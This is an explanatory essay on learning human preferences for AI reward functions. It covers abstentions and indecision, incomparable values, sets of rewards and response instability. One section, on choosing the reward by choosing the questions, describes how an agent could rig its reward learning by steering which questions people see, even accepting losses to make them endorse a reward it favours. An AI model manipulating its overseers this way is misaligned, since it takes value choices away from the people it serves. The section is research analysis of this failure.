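Flanigan and Si used simulations to find out what happens when people have to answer while indifferent or in conflict. The agent had to learn how to choose among five candidates, each described by five features. It knew the features but not how much weight the person gave them. It assumed that answers followed the Bradley–Terry model and chose its questions by information gain. The simulated people followed this model when they had decided. When they hadn't, they flipped a coin, followed their most important priority, or picked the candidate most like themselves. Both thresholds were 0.25, and the researchers repeated the test with 40 sets of weights.

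They measured the agent's regret, under the true weights, for the candidate it chose. The table gives average regret as a percentage of the typical gap between the best and worst candidates. Worst-case regret is the largest loss that any set of candidates could cause, as a percentage of the largest possible gap.

| What people do when undecided | Average regret | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
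| Flip a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Follow their top priority | 1.1% | 17% |
| Pick the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

The average losses are small because an agent can get the weights somewhat wrong and still choose the right candidate most of the time. The weights were far off, with errors of 14% to 24% of the largest possible. When people followed their top priority, the agent gave it too much weight in 38 of 40 runs. When people chose candidates like themselves, the agent shifted weight towards their own characteristics in 35 of 40.

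Following the top priority causes more regret on average than flipping a coin, but less in the worst case. Flanigan and Si explain that an agent that overrates the top priority at least errs in favour of something the person cares about a lot. Coin flips push the weights in arbitrary directions, and with an unlucky set of candidates, the error can lead to a bad choice.

Whether the average or the worst case matters more depends on how the agent will use the weights. An agent that picks between ordinary options will rarely lose much, but one that can search for unusual options, as in the example of filling the universe with videos, may find those on which its weights are most wrong.

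Real people probably don't behave like any of the three simulated types. The kidney votes suggest that undecided people lean the same way as everyone else, which would make the losses smaller. But that study can't show how individuals resolved their indecision.

### Learning from indecision

An alternative is to let people say that they can't decide. Flanigan and Si compared three agents. One learned from these answers, one discarded them, and one forced people to choose. For the third, they made the favourable assumption that everyone gave perfect Bradley–Terry answers. The table gives results for thresholds of 0.4. The weight error is the sum of the errors in the five weights and can be at most 2.

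| How the agent treats indecision | Weight error after 100 questions | Average regret after 25 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Records it | 0.014 | 0.03% |
| Forces a choice | 0.16 | 1.2% |
| Discards it | 0.34 | 1.8% |

The agent that recorded indecision got its weight error below 0.05 after about 25 questions, a realistic number to ask one person. As expected, it beat the agent that threw answers away, but it also beat the agent that received a perfectly well-behaved answer to every question. Forcing people to choose did better only at the highest thresholds, where they were undecided about nearly everything.

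An undecided answer can be useful because it limits a person's possible weights from both sides, whereas a choice limits them from only one. In a simplified case, suppose a person cares only about age and dependants, with weights $\omega$ and $1-\omega$. Patient A has the largest possible advantage on age, and patient B has the largest possible advantage on dependants. Then $r = 1$ and $\kappa = 2\omega - 1$. Leaving noise aside, a forced answer shows only whether $\omega$ is above or below 0.5. If the person can abstain and $\tau_\kappa$ is 0.4, choosing A means that $\omega$ is at least 0.7, choosing B means that it is at most 0.3, and "I can't decide" means that it is in between.

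The agent needs to know the thresholds to use this reasoning, so Flanigan and Si also tested an agent that had to learn them along with the weights. It learned almost as fast as one that knew the thresholds from the start. Knowing the exact shape of the noise also made little difference.

These simulations do favour abstentions in another way, though. Simulated people report conflict with some noise, but they report indifference exactly when $r$ is below the threshold, so each answer gives the agent a perfectly reliable fact about the weights. Real people surely aren't so consistent about what is too trivial to decide.

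### Why discarding abstentions biases the result

People don't abstain at random, so the remaining answers are a biased sample. If the scaled difference is 2 and the threshold for conflict is 1, the same numbers as in the earlier example, then 94% of the answers left after the agent discards abstentions are A. The Bradley–Terry formula converts that into a difference of 2.7 instead of 2. Collecting more answers of the same kind makes the agent more confident in the wrong value. Changing $\beta$ won't remove the error, because the threshold for conflict varies with how much is at stake in each question.

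Discarding reports of indifference causes a different problem, because it removes the best evidence that a feature has little weight. Someone who hardly cares about age, for example, will be indifferent whenever two patients differ mainly in age. An agent that ignores those answers learns only from questions in which something else mattered to the person, and may keep whatever weight on age it started with. In Flanigan and Si's simulations, with both thresholds at 0.6, the discarding agent still had a weight error of 0.62 after 100 questions, compared with 0.012 for the agent that recorded indecision.

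Robotics researchers sometimes simulate abstentions too. In B-Pref, the benchmark of simulated human errors, a teacher may skip a question when both clips of behaviour are poor. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) adapts this by ignoring a random fraction of the labels during training, which wastes data but doesn't bias the result. If real people skip questions because both clips are poor, the missing answers would mostly concern bad behaviour, so a method that passes a test with random skipping could still be biased in use.

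Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan (2026), in *Risk-optimal active learning with informative abstention*, work out when an agent can learn from an abstention. They study classification, where the agent asks people for the correct category of an item. If $\rho$ is the probability that the person answers, the information from seeing whether they answer is proportional to $\rho(1-\rho)$, so it is zero if the person always answers. It is also zero if the person's tendency to abstain is unrelated to what the agent is trying to learn. Even when the two are related, an agent that doesn't know the person's abstention habits may be unable to separate them from what it is trying to learn.

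They tested their method on 2,999 consumer complaints that ten people had sorted into categories. These people abstained on about 3% of the easiest tenth of the complaints and 17% of the hardest tenth, which supports the idea that real abstentions carry information. Choosing questions using this information reduced the error rate by only about 0.1 percentage points, compared with a method that only avoided questions likely to go unanswered. When each person was analysed separately, the gain was clear for only one of the ten. With the smallest number of questions, asking about the most uncertain complaints worked better.

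The result of the complaints test doesn't contradict Flanigan and Si's results. All the methods in the test learned from abstentions, so the comparison measures only the benefit of choosing questions differently. Complaints also have correct categories, which preferences may lack. Still, the test is a reason not to expect the large gains from simulations to carry over to real people.

### Abstaining to save effort

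All of this assumes that people abstain because they are undecided, but they may just want to finish the survey. Survey researchers have argued about this for decades. *The Impact Of "No Opinion" Response Options On Data Quality* (2002) reports nine experiments in three household surveys. People with the least education were the most attracted to a "no opinion" option. The researchers concluded that the option discourages some people from working out opinions they could have given, and that it doesn't improve the remaining answers. Later findings have been mixed. If less educated people do abstain more often, an agent that discards abstentions will give them less influence over the reward.

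Veldwijk, Lambooij and colleagues (2014), in *The Effect of Including an Opt-Out Option in Discrete Choice Experiments*, asked 781 Dutch people with type 2 diabetes to choose between lifestyle programmes. Each person answered nine questions with an opt-out and nine without. 21.4% chose the opt-out every time it was offered. Some of them presumably wanted no programme and others may have wanted to avoid the effort of choosing, but their recorded answers are identical.

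Flanigan and Si accept that their simulations may be too favourable because their simulated people never abstain out of laziness. An agent can allow for laziness, but it then learns less from each abstention. In the happy-video case, ten "about equal" answers in a row multiplied the odds that the two outcomes were equally good by about 1,560. Suppose the agent assumes that the person abstains 30% of the time whatever the options are, and otherwise answers as before. Each abstention then multiplies the odds by only about 1.4, and ten multiply them by about 23. If the person does abstain this way, an agent that assumed no laziness would be far too confident that the outcomes were equally good.

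The health economics paper *Methodology to derive preference for health screening programmes using discrete choice experiments* recommends one remedy, a "dual response" design in which people first make a forced choice and then say whether they would rather opt out. Everyone has to compare the options, so abstaining no longer saves effort. The agent also learns which way an undecided person leans, which McElfresh and colleagues could only estimate by comparing two groups. But people still have to make the choice they find painful or arbitrary, so the agent should give the forced answer less weight when the person then opts out. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest offering people an "unsure" option and tracking how often they use it, which could at least reveal someone who uses it for everything.

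### One button or two

An agent could also ask people which kind of indecision they are experiencing. In Flanigan and Si's simulations, an agent that offered separate buttons for indifference and conflict learned at almost the same speed as one that offered a single "I can't decide" button.

This is probably because the agent already knew which features mattered. If two candidates differ greatly on things the person cares about, an abstention must mean conflict, and if they hardly differ, it must mean indifference. An agent that hasn't yet learned which features matter, such as whether happiness or footage is what counts, can't make this inference.

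The distinction also matters after the agent has learned the weights. Flanigan and Si point out that indifference shows where a decision can be flexible, for instance to accommodate somebody else, while conflict shows where it is morally difficult. They measure regret against the decision rule with the highest weighted total, but explicitly decline to say that the person would prefer that rule. In the trolley example, the total favours your mother over the thousand strangers by 0.05, and an agent that acted on that margin would be settling a question you could not settle yourself.

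## The view that some questions have no correct answer

Even the models of indecision assume that a definite reward exists. The undecided people in Flanigan and Si's simulations have exact weights for everything they care about, and the agent succeeds if it recovers them. Another view is that, for some questions, no such weights exist, so no number of answers will reveal them.

Armstrong holds this view. In the AXRP interview, he says that there is no "true essence of human value" for an AI to discover. People have fragments of values that they formed in particular circumstances, and the fragments often conflict when someone tries to write them down or extend them. His example is the question of how many human lives the Mona Lisa is worth. He says the answer is undefined for anyone who hasn't sat down to work it out, and that several answers are possible.

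People do extend their values anyway, and Armstrong thinks legal equality is a fairly successful case. People's feelings about what is fair vary widely depending on how the story is told. Legal equality preserves some of these feelings and leaves out others. He suspects that if a society forgot the concept and built a new one from the same feelings, it might end up with something quite different.

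Armstrong suggests that in such cases an agent can start with people's meta-preferences (preferences about their own preferences, such as wanting them to be simple or consistent). These rule out many extrapolations, but several may survive, and which one people choose may depend on how someone presents the problem. He suggests that the agent might then act on a cautious mixture of the remaining extrapolations and accept that it will never "learn" anything more.

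### Neither better, worse nor equal

Philosophers have reached a similar position by considering ordinary choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives Joseph Raz's example of a person who could succeed as either a lawyer or a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, but they don't seem equally good, since a slightly better legal career wouldn't clearly be better than the musical one. Philosophers call this relation incomparability or incommensurability, though some give the two words different meanings.

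Raz also discusses an offer of a large sum of money to leave your spouse for a month. He thinks that refusing to put a price on companionship is part of what makes a person capable of companionship. If he is right, someone who won't answer an agent's question about the price is rejecting the question, rather than being indifferent or torn. None of the response models so far allows for this.

Ruth Chang thinks many such options can be compared after all. *The Possibility of Parity* challenges the assumption that one thing can only be better than another, worse or equally good, and adds a fourth relation, "on a par". Chang's example is Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative than the other, and their fields are too different for them to be exactly equal. To show that they are still comparable, she imagines a line of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the last, that runs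 from Michelangelo down to someone plainly less creative than Mozart. She thinks one small step can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one. Since the last sculptor is comparable with Mozart, everyone else in the line must be too, including Michelangelo.

Critics have questioned that argument, and it looks a lot like the argument that losing one hair never makes a man bald. But parity has a practical consequence that doesn't depend on that argument. Chang thinks people can settle a choice between options on a par by committing to one of them, which gives them a new reason to choose it. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* gives the example of choosing a partner. If you commit to Harry, you make him the best person to spend your life with, whereas if you only drift into the relationship, he remains on a par with Tom and Dick.

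On this account, a person's answer can create the preference that the agent is trying to learn. Chang holds that a person's values change only if they actually commit, so the agent can't get the same result by predicting the answer. *Ruth Chang* (2026), an article in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, reports her advice to designers that AI systems should recognise hard choices and present them to people, because forcing a ranking on options that are on a par distorts people's values. But someone who drifts and someone who commits may click the same button, so the agent would also need to find out which the person had done.

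### Vague values

John Broome thinks there is no fourth relation and that all these cases are vague. In a collection edited by Andersson and Herlitz, he compares "better" with "redder". A pure red is definitely redder than a reddish orange, and a bluish purple definitely isn't, but for some colours between the red and the purple there is no definite answer. Broome uses supervaluationism, a theory on which a vague word has many acceptable precise meanings, or sharpenings. A statement is definitely true only if it is true on every sharpening. If law is better than music on some sharpenings of "better" and worse on others, neither career is definitely better.

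His main argument concerns a student of Jean-Paul Sartre's in wartime France, who had to choose between looking after his mother and leaving to join the Free French. Suppose the student could leave by a fairly safe route on the first day, but he stays. The next day only a more dangerous route is open, and he takes it. Neither choice seems wrong by itself, yet he leaves by the dangerous route when he could have taken the safe one.

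If "better" is vague, the student has definitely made a mistake. Every sharpening ranks the safe route above the dangerous one. So on any sharpening, either the safe route is better than staying and his first choice was wrong, or staying is better than the dangerous route and his second was. There may be no fact about which choice was the mistake. Broome thinks this is the right result, and that his opponents can't explain it as well.

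Chang disagrees about the result. In her example, someone turns down banking for interior design, then gives up design for the same banking job without its bonus. She thinks this person may have made no mistake, because people are free to change direction in hard choices, even at a cost. She also points out that stipulating an answer can settle whether a balding man counts as bald, but not whether banking is the better career.

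*Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2019) draws on both views. It treats uncertainty about which values an AI system should follow as a problem of vagueness, and uses Chang's theory to illustrate the dilemmas designers face. But the two views have different implications for an agent that makes a series of linked decisions for someone. If Broome is right, the agent should stick to one sharpening throughout, whereas if Chang is right, it should sometimes let the person switch, even if they end up with something worse than they could have had.

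### A fact that nobody can know

Timothy Williamson defends epistemicism, the view that every borderline statement is either true or false but we can't know which. For example, he holds that there is an exact number of hairs at which a man stops being bald. If that number had been slightly different, we would have made the same judgements about borderline cases, so even a correct judgement would be lucky and wouldn't count as knowledge.

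Applied to values, epistemicism implies that one career is better or the two are exactly equal, but that nobody, including the person choosing, can find out which. This differs from ordinary ignorance, which people can overcome by learning more about the careers.

The table summarises what each view implies for an agent that has asked a hard question and received no clear answer.

| View | Is there a correct answer? | Should the agent keep asking? | What it can do next |
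|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ignorance | Yes, and people can find it | Yes, if the answer is worth the effort | Act on the most probable reward, or average |
| Epistemicism | Yes, but nobody can know it | No | Average over the possibilities |
| Vagueness | No option is definitely better | No, once it knows the case is borderline | Choose something that is best on some sharpening, and be consistent |
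| Parity | Yes: the options are on a par | Once, to let the person commit | Follow the commitment, if there is one |

The agent should stop asking under either epistemicism or vagueness, but for different reasons. Under epistemicism there is a hidden fact, so the agent can reasonably give each possibility a probability and average over them. If the question is vague, there is no fact, and it isn't clear what those probabilities would be probabilities of.

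Epistemicism also conflicts with the Boltzmann model, although both assume a fixed reward. In the Boltzmann model, any difference in reward, however small, affects people's answers. With $\beta = 2$ and a gap of 0.01, people pick the better option 50.5% of the time, and roughly 40,000 independent answers are enough to detect this. If the fact about which option is better is truly unknowable, people's answers can't track it this way. An agent that models unknowable facts with the Boltzmann formula will therefore keep asking long after it should have stopped.

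The agent can also stop with a false conclusion. Suppose a question has no correct answer and people pick A or B with equal probability. An agent with $\beta = 2$, a reward gap of 1 and even starting odds on $H_1$ and $H_2$ keeps asking until it is 99% sure of one of them, which requires one answer to lead the other by three. The lead goes up or down by one with each response, so it takes nine questions on average to reach three in either direction. The agent is then more than 99% sure of a hypothesis that was selected by chance.

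### A set of rewards

An agent can't avoid this mistake if it can't represent a question without a correct answer, and Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that current agents can't. A single reward function gives each option a number, so the agent must rank any two options or treat them as tied. Economists call this requirement the completeness axiom, and incomparable options violate it.

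Wang thinks that handing these cases to people won't work in many settings. A self-driving car, for example, chooses a new path at every time step by minimising a weighted sum of safety, comfort, progress and other terms. It can't stop to ask its passengers how to share out the risk.

Economists have long had a mathematical alternative. Robert Aumann studied expected utility without the completeness axiom in 1962. He showed that, under suitable conditions, there is still a utility function that agrees with every strict preference the person has. But that function also ranks the pairs that the person left unranked, and nothing in it shows which pairs those were. In 2004, Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved that a set of functions can represent such preferences exactly. If the preferences satisfy the other standard axioms, there is a set $U$ of reward functions such that

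$$A \succsim B \quad\text{if and only if}\quad \mathbb{E}[r(A)] \ge \mathbb{E}[r(B)] \ \text{ for every } r \in U.$$

Here $A \succsim B$ means that A is at least as good as B, and A and B can be gambles because the formula uses expectations. If every function in the set gives A and B the same value, they are equally good. If some functions put A higher and others put B higher, neither ranks above the other. This is Broome's rule with reward functions in place of sharpenings.

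Armstrong thinks the concept of "liberty", for example, may have no unambiguous extension. Suppose $H_1$ and $H_2$ now extrapolate it differently, so that $H_1$ rewards freedom from interference and $H_2$ rewards having the means to do what you want. A government agent has a plan to repeal regulations, worth 10 under $H_1$ and 1 under $H_2$, and a plan to fund public services, worth 1 under $H_1$ and 10 under $H_2$.

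An agent that gives each hypothesis a probability of 50% values both plans at 5.5, so it considers them equal. If the first plan improves slightly, to 10.5 under $H_1$ and 1.5 under $H_2$, its average rises to 6 and the agent prefers it. An agent with the set $\{H_1, H_2\}$ doesn't rank the two plans, even after the improvement, because $H_2$ still gives the second plan a much higher value. This agent does rank the improved plan above the original, since its value is higher under both functions.

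The two agents also respond differently to evidence. The 50% agent expects further answers to move its probabilities towards 0 or 1, so it may value another question highly. If the set correctly describes what the person values, no answer will show that one of its members was right all along. The person might still reduce the set by committing to one of the two meanings, as Chang suggests.

Deciding which functions belong in the set is difficult. One popular method, Pareto optimisation, keeps an option unless another is better on at least one objective and no worse on the rest. Wang cites a study of liver transplants that used it to compare policies by total deaths, regional fairness and transport distance and left the final choice to policymakers. But Pareto optimisation can't distinguish a hard choice from an easy one. If one option prevents the Holocaust and the other provides a piece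 of cake, both are Pareto-optimal, because each is better than the other on one objective.

Pareto optimisation fails here because its set of possible values includes each objective on its own, as if that objective could be all that the person cares about. A better set would contain only overall trade-offs that the person could accept, and none of these would put the cake first. The agent still has to learn which trade-offs are acceptable, so it has good reason to ask people questions even if some of their values are indeterminate.

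### Averages and cautious mixtures

An agent can use a set to rule out options that are worse than others, but several often remain. Suppose the government agent has a third plan, to repeal some regulations and fund some services, which is worth 4 under each hypothesis. No plan beats another under both hypotheses, so the agent can't use the set to rank any of the three.

Andersson and Herlitz describe two rules for such cases. One, from the economist Amartya Sen, allows any option that isn't worse than another, which here means all three plans. The other, which suits the vagueness view, allows any option that is best on at least one sharpening. That rules out the compromise, because under each hypothesis one of the extreme plans is worth 10. The compromise is still ruled out if weighted averages of $H_1$ and $H_2$ are added to the set, because on any weighting at least one of the extreme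 plans is worth 5.5 or more.

Averaging with equal probabilities also favours the extremes, by 5.5 to 4. Armstrong's alternative is to maximise

$$R = \log R_1 + \log R_2,$$

where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the rewards under the two hypotheses. Logarithms have diminishing returns. Raising a reward from 1 to 2 adds 0.69 to the total, while raising it from 9 to 10 adds only 0.11, so it is expensive to neglect either hypothesis. Armstrong applies this mixture to the happy-video case. He expects an agent that maximised it to produce a lot of videos but also a lot of happy people.

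The table compares the rules, first with the original values and then with 10 added to every value.

| Plan | Value under $H_1$, $H_2$ | Average | Sum of logs | Values plus 10 | Average | Sum of logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeal regulations | 10, 1 | **5.5** | 2.30 | 20, 11 | **15.5** | **5.39** |
| Fund services | 1, 10 | **5.5** | 2.30 | 11, 20 | **15.5** | **5.39** |
| Some of each | 4, 4 | 4 | **2.77** | 14, 14 | 14 | 5.28 |

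With the original values, the log rule ranks the compromise first. After the addition, it ranks the compromise last, although the differences between the plans are exactly the same as before. Maximising a sum of logs is the same as maximising the product of the rewards. If we add $k$ to every value, an extreme plan therefore beats the compromise when

$$(10+k)(1+k) > (4+k)^2,$$

which simplifies to $k > 2$. The rule also fails in the other direction. Subtracting 1 from every value makes one reward under each extreme plan zero. Its logarithm is then minus infinity, so the agent would avoid those plans however good they were under the other hypothesis. Subtracting more leaves the rule with logarithms of negative numbers, which it can't use.

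In the Boltzmann model, people's answers depend only on differences in reward, so the agent can't learn where zero should be from comparison questions, however many it asks. Somebody has to choose the zero point, and that choice can determine which plan the agent picks.

In bargaining theory, the standard zero is the outcome each party would get without a deal. John Nash's bargaining solution, which also maximises a product, measures each party's gain from that outcome. Two extrapolations of "liberty" can't walk away from a deal, so they have no such outcome to use as zero. One could set zero at whatever would happen if the agent did nothing, but then the result would depend on how well things were already going.

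Averaging has the opposite weakness, because multiplying every reward under one hypothesis can change which plan has the highest average, while adding a constant to them can't. Doubling the rewards under $H_2$ makes the averages 6 for repealing regulations, 10.5 for funding services and 6 for the compromise. This doesn't change the log rule's ranking, because it adds the same amount to every plan's score. Comparisons determine the scale of a reward only if the agent already knows $\beta$, so both rules need information that the answers don't provide.

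Armstrong has also suggested a smooth version of the minimum. The plain minimum gives the compromise a score of 4 and each extreme a score of 1, and adding 10 to every reward preserves that order. But adding 10 only under $H_2$ changes the pairs to (10, 11), (1, 20) and (4, 14), so repealing regulations has the highest minimum. This rule also requires the two rewards to have the same zero point.

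The choice is harder if the agent can also pick a plan at random. Tossing a coin between the two extreme plans gives an expected reward of 5.5 under each hypothesis. This is higher than the compromise's reward under both functions in the set, so the coin toss is better by the rule of Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok. It is also better by the log rule if the agent takes logarithms of the expected rewards, which gives 3.41. If the agent instead takes the logarithms for each outcome and then averages, the coin toss scores 2.30 and loses to the compromise. Someone who wants a cautious agent probably means the second version, because the coin toss always ends in a plan that one hypothesis rates at 1.

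In the AXRP interview, Armstrong calls the log rule a placeholder and says that it doesn't work for values that are strictly opposed. Suppose that one hypothesis rewards a plan with $c + x$ and the other with $c - x$. The product is $c^2 - x^2$, which is highest when $x$ is zero, so the agent does best by having no effect on what the hypotheses disagree about. Armstrong's example of values that can't be combined is a reward for human flourishing and one for extreme suffering. He thinks that most real disagreements between extrapolations are milder, and that a wide range of trade-offs between, say, liberty and the absence of pain would lead to very good worlds. If that is true, the exact choice of zero point matters less, though an agent with a badly chosen one could still pick an extreme plan.

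Armstrong has also proposed a way to measure how much is at stake. The measure is the average of the best values the agent could achieve under each hypothesis if it knew that hypothesis was correct, minus the best average that a single plan can achieve. In the liberty example this is $10 - 5.5 = 4.5$. If one plan were best under both hypotheses, the difference would be zero and the agent wouldn't need to choose between them. If the difference is large, he suggests that the agent become cautious or ask people for more information.

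### Choosing the reward by choosing the questions

Asking people can also go wrong if the agent can predict their answers. Suppose people who have just read about intrusive officials endorse $H_1$, and people who have just read about poverty endorse $H_2$. An agent that knows this can choose its reward by choosing which question to ask. Armstrong describes this as an agent that chooses its own reward function and gets humans to approve it.

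An agent that uses Bayes' rule properly has some protection. For any question $q$,

$$\sum_a P(a \mid q)\,P(H \mid a, q) = P(H).$$

The agent's posterior for a hypothesis, averaged over the answers it might receive, equals its prior, so the agent can't expect any question to push its beliefs in a direction it has picked in advance. If it is certain that a question about poverty will lead people to endorse $H_2$, it learns nothing when they do. This holds only if the response model includes the effect of the question. An agent that takes answers at face value, or adopts whatever reward people endorse, lacks this protection.

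*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020), which Armstrong co-wrote, studies this problem formally. A learning process is riggable if the agent's actions can change the reward it should expect to learn. The paper shows that an agent with a riggable process may choose actions that are certain to lose reward under every reward function it might learn, to push its learning in a particular direction.

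The liberty example shows how this could happen. Suppose the agent adopts whatever people endorse, and its best plan is worth 10 under $H_1$ and 12 under $H_2$. Asking about officials doesn't reduce the reward, but asking about poverty requires a campaign that reduces it by 1 under both hypotheses. The agent will run the campaign, because $12 - 1$ is more than 10. The same final plan without the campaign would have scored higher under both rewards, but then people would have endorsed $H_1$ and the agent would have pursued that instead.

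Even when the process is unriggable, the agent can sometimes reverse what it learns. If $H_1$ and $H_2$ are equally likely, the agent can arrange to learn $H_1$ whenever it would have learned $H_2$, and the other way round, without changing the average. The paper therefore also defines a stronger property, uninfluenceability, under which the agent learns about facts that its actions can't change. In one of the paper's simulations, the correct reward is whatever a mother says it is. A standard learning agent there has a nominally higher estimate of its value, but its true reward is 2.45.

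If a question has no correct answer, the agent has no fact about the answer to learn, and it is harder to say what the agent has done wrong by steering people. It hasn't hidden the truth from them, and the extrapolation they endorse may be acceptable. The objection is that the agent made a choice that should have been theirs. On Chang's view this matters a great deal, because the choice creates part of what they value.

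Armstrong suggests giving the agent examples of questions that people have labelled as manipulative or honest, and having it prefer the honest ones. It could also propose new questions and ask people to label them. But these labels are also human answers, so a sufficiently capable agent could predict them and could influence which questions people regard as honest. Armstrong thinks that people would then have nothing left to teach the agent, because it would know how it could have obtained the opposite of any lesson they gave. It would have to finish extending their values using its own judgement, perhaps with an extra layer of caution.

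Designers could try to prevent this by committing to an unriggable learning process before the agent starts learning, but they would have to decide a great deal in advance. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* warns that a learning process people can modify while it is running will almost certainly be riggable. Protecting people from being steered may therefore mean giving up some of their power to correct the agent later.

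## When the same person gives contradictory answers

Suppose someone picks A on Monday and B on Friday, though nothing relevant has changed. One answer may have been a mistake, in which case collecting more answers should show which one. The person may have changed their mind, so that both answers were right when they gave them. Or they may have had no settled preference on either day and made up each answer when asked.

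Response instability is how often a person answers the same question differently on different occasions. Most preference surveys can't measure it because they include each question only once. In two studies, overlapping groups of researchers, most of them at Duke University, had participants make the same choices between kidney patients many times.

### The same question, up to twenty times

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session contained 60 pairs of patients. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their features reordered so that people wouldn't recognise the pairs. The researchers analysed only people who had answered at least 300 questions, 19 in the first experiment and 52 in the second.

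Stability here means the share of a person's answers that matched the one they gave more often. In the second experiment, people saw each repeated pair twice per session. They were 99.0% to 99.6% stable on the three pairs with an obvious answer and 85.8% to 87.9% stable on the three controversial pairs. Only 5 of the 52 people gave the same answer every time on all six pairs.

Even with a stability of 86%, contradictions are common. Someone who gives one answer 86% of the time and the other 14% of the time will contradict themselves in $2 \times 0.86 \times 0.14$, or 24%, of pairs of answers. The average was lower, about 20%, because some people were perfectly stable and others close to random. An agent that asked the same person one of these controversial questions twice would therefore have had about a one in five chance of getting opposite answers.

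Misclicks can explain only a few of the reversals. After each choice in the second experiment, people saw a window identifying the patient they had chosen and had to confirm the choice or go back. They went back in fewer than 2% of trials on any repeated pair. Haste doesn't explain the reversals either. On the controversial pairs, people took 11 to 14 seconds on average when they went against their usual answer and 9 to 10 seconds when they gave it. The number of differences between the patients also wasn't decisive, since the patients in one of the obvious pairs differed on all five features, as did those in every controversial pair.

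The closeness of the choice did matter. Boerstler and colleagues fitted weights to each person's answers with the Bradley–Terry model and used them to score both patients in each pair. People were more stable when the scores were further apart (a rank correlation of 0.54 on the controversial pairs). The fitting included the repeated pairs, which probably exaggerates the link, because splitting evenly on a pair pulls a person's fitted scores for those two patients together.

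### A larger study

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, avoided that problem by estimating difficulty only from the other pairs. They invited people to five sessions, about two days apart on average, and analysed the 404 who completed at least three and passed the attention checks. Each session again had 60 comparisons, now with eight features per patient. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session. Two of these had seven features favouring one patient and one favouring the other. Two more had two features favouring each patient and the rest equal, and the last two had four favouring each.

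People departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison, and did so less often on the two lopsided ones. A rate of 20% is quite high, because even random answers would produce a rate of only about 34%. Someone who tossed a coin all six times they saw a comparison would still give their more frequent answer 66% of the time on average, since that answer always makes up at least half the total.

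Instability also rose with each person's own estimated difficulty. It was higher for people whose fitted models used more features, and slightly higher for those who took longer to answer. Keswani and colleagues conclude that the reversals are not just random noise, because they are associated with how people deliberate.

The Boltzmann model predicts the link with difficulty, so the link doesn't support that conclusion. If $p$ is the chance that a person picks the better option, two independent answers contradict each other with probability $2p(1-p)$. Under the model, this probability is 50% at a tie, 21% when the scaled difference $d$ is 2 and under 4% when $d$ is 4. If the reward gap were about two and a half times as large for obvious pairs as for controversial ones, a person with one fixed reward and one $\beta$ could be about 99% stable on the obvious pairs and 86% stable on the controversial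 ones.

Judgements of chatbot replies show a similar pattern. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days. When they had first called a reply "much better", they preferred it again 74% of the time, compared with 59% for "slightly better". With so few comparisons, the difference could be due to chance, and some of the changed answers may have moved only to "about the same". The researchers dropped the slight preferences when training and testing their reward model. That removes the least stable answers, but Boerstler and colleagues point out that answers to difficult questions are also the most informative about where a person's decision would flip.

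### Drift

In the simple Boltzmann model, if the reward and $\beta$ are fixed, a person's two answers to the same question are as likely to differ after five minutes as after two weeks. Evidence that answers differ more often as the time between them grows would therefore count against the model.

Boerstler and colleagues looked for changes in how people decided by fitting a separate model to each session and comparing the models' predictions on every possible pair of patients. In the second experiment, models of two sessions from the same person agreed on 80% of pairs, compared with 73% for models of two different people. As a baseline, the researchers fitted models to answers generated from a fixed list of rules, and those models agreed on 89% of pairs. The researchers took the gap between the baseline and the same-person result as evidence that people change their decision process between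 sessions. But the generated answers contained no mistakes, so a person with fixed weights who sometimes makes mistakes would also produce models that agree less often than the baseline.

The larger study has better evidence because it compares sessions separated by different lengths of time. The further apart two sessions were, the less their fitted models agreed. The correlation is weak (−0.12), but random errors around a fixed reward would produce no correlation.

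Keswani and colleagues then tried to separate people who had simplified their reasoning from people whose answers fluctuated arbitrarily. They split the participants at the median on two measures: how stable their answers were, and how well their session models agreed. To measure how complicated a person's reasoning was, they calculated the entropy of the fitted model,

$$-\sum_k w_k \ln w_k,$$

where $w_k$ is feature $k$'s share of the total importance. Entropy is zero if one feature decides everything and 2.08 if all eight count equally.

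| Answers | Session models | People | What happened over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Low entropy, which fell further |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Higher entropy at first, which also fell |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | High entropy, with no clear change |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | The highest entropy, with large shifts in the weights |

People in the first two groups relied more and more on the feature they considered most important, a pattern that independent slips wouldn't produce. People in the third group seem to have kept the same complicated way of deciding but applied it inconsistently. Keswani and colleagues suggest that people in the fourth group, who answered faster than those in the third, may have treated each case separately or answered more randomly.

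The evidence that the fourth group's weights really changed is weaker than it looks. The researchers report a strong correlation (0.74) between session number and the shift in the weights, but they define the shift as a running total, which can only grow. With sixty noisy answers per session, the fitted weights would also vary between sessions even if the person's real weights stayed the same.

Prediction errors give some independent evidence. A neural version of the Bradley–Terry model, trained separately on each person, had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the fourth group than for the first. For a language model trained on everyone's answers together, the difference was 5 points. Higher error alone doesn't show that a model has learned the wrong values, because random answers can't be predicted. But the error for the fourth group also grew with the number of questions since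 training, which constant noise wouldn't cause. This growth was clear for models trained on three of the four sessions tested.

Even a clear trend can be hard to interpret, because people who come to rely on one feature may have worked out what matters to them or may be tired. In the first case, the agent should learn from their later answers, and in the second, from their earlier ones. Keswani and colleagues accept that choices alone can't show which explanation is right, and recommend collecting people's reasons as well. Those reasons may not be fully reliable, though. At the end of their study, people in the two groups with stable answers rated more features as important than their choices seemed to depend on.

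### Four ways to update

How the agent treats a reversal depends on what it takes the reversal to mean. Suppose it asks someone the liberty question once a week for ten weeks. Answer A favours $H_1$, freedom from interference, and B favours $H_2$, having the means to do what you want. The person answers A for the first five weeks and B for the last five. As in the earlier examples, $\beta$ is 2 and the reward gap is 1.

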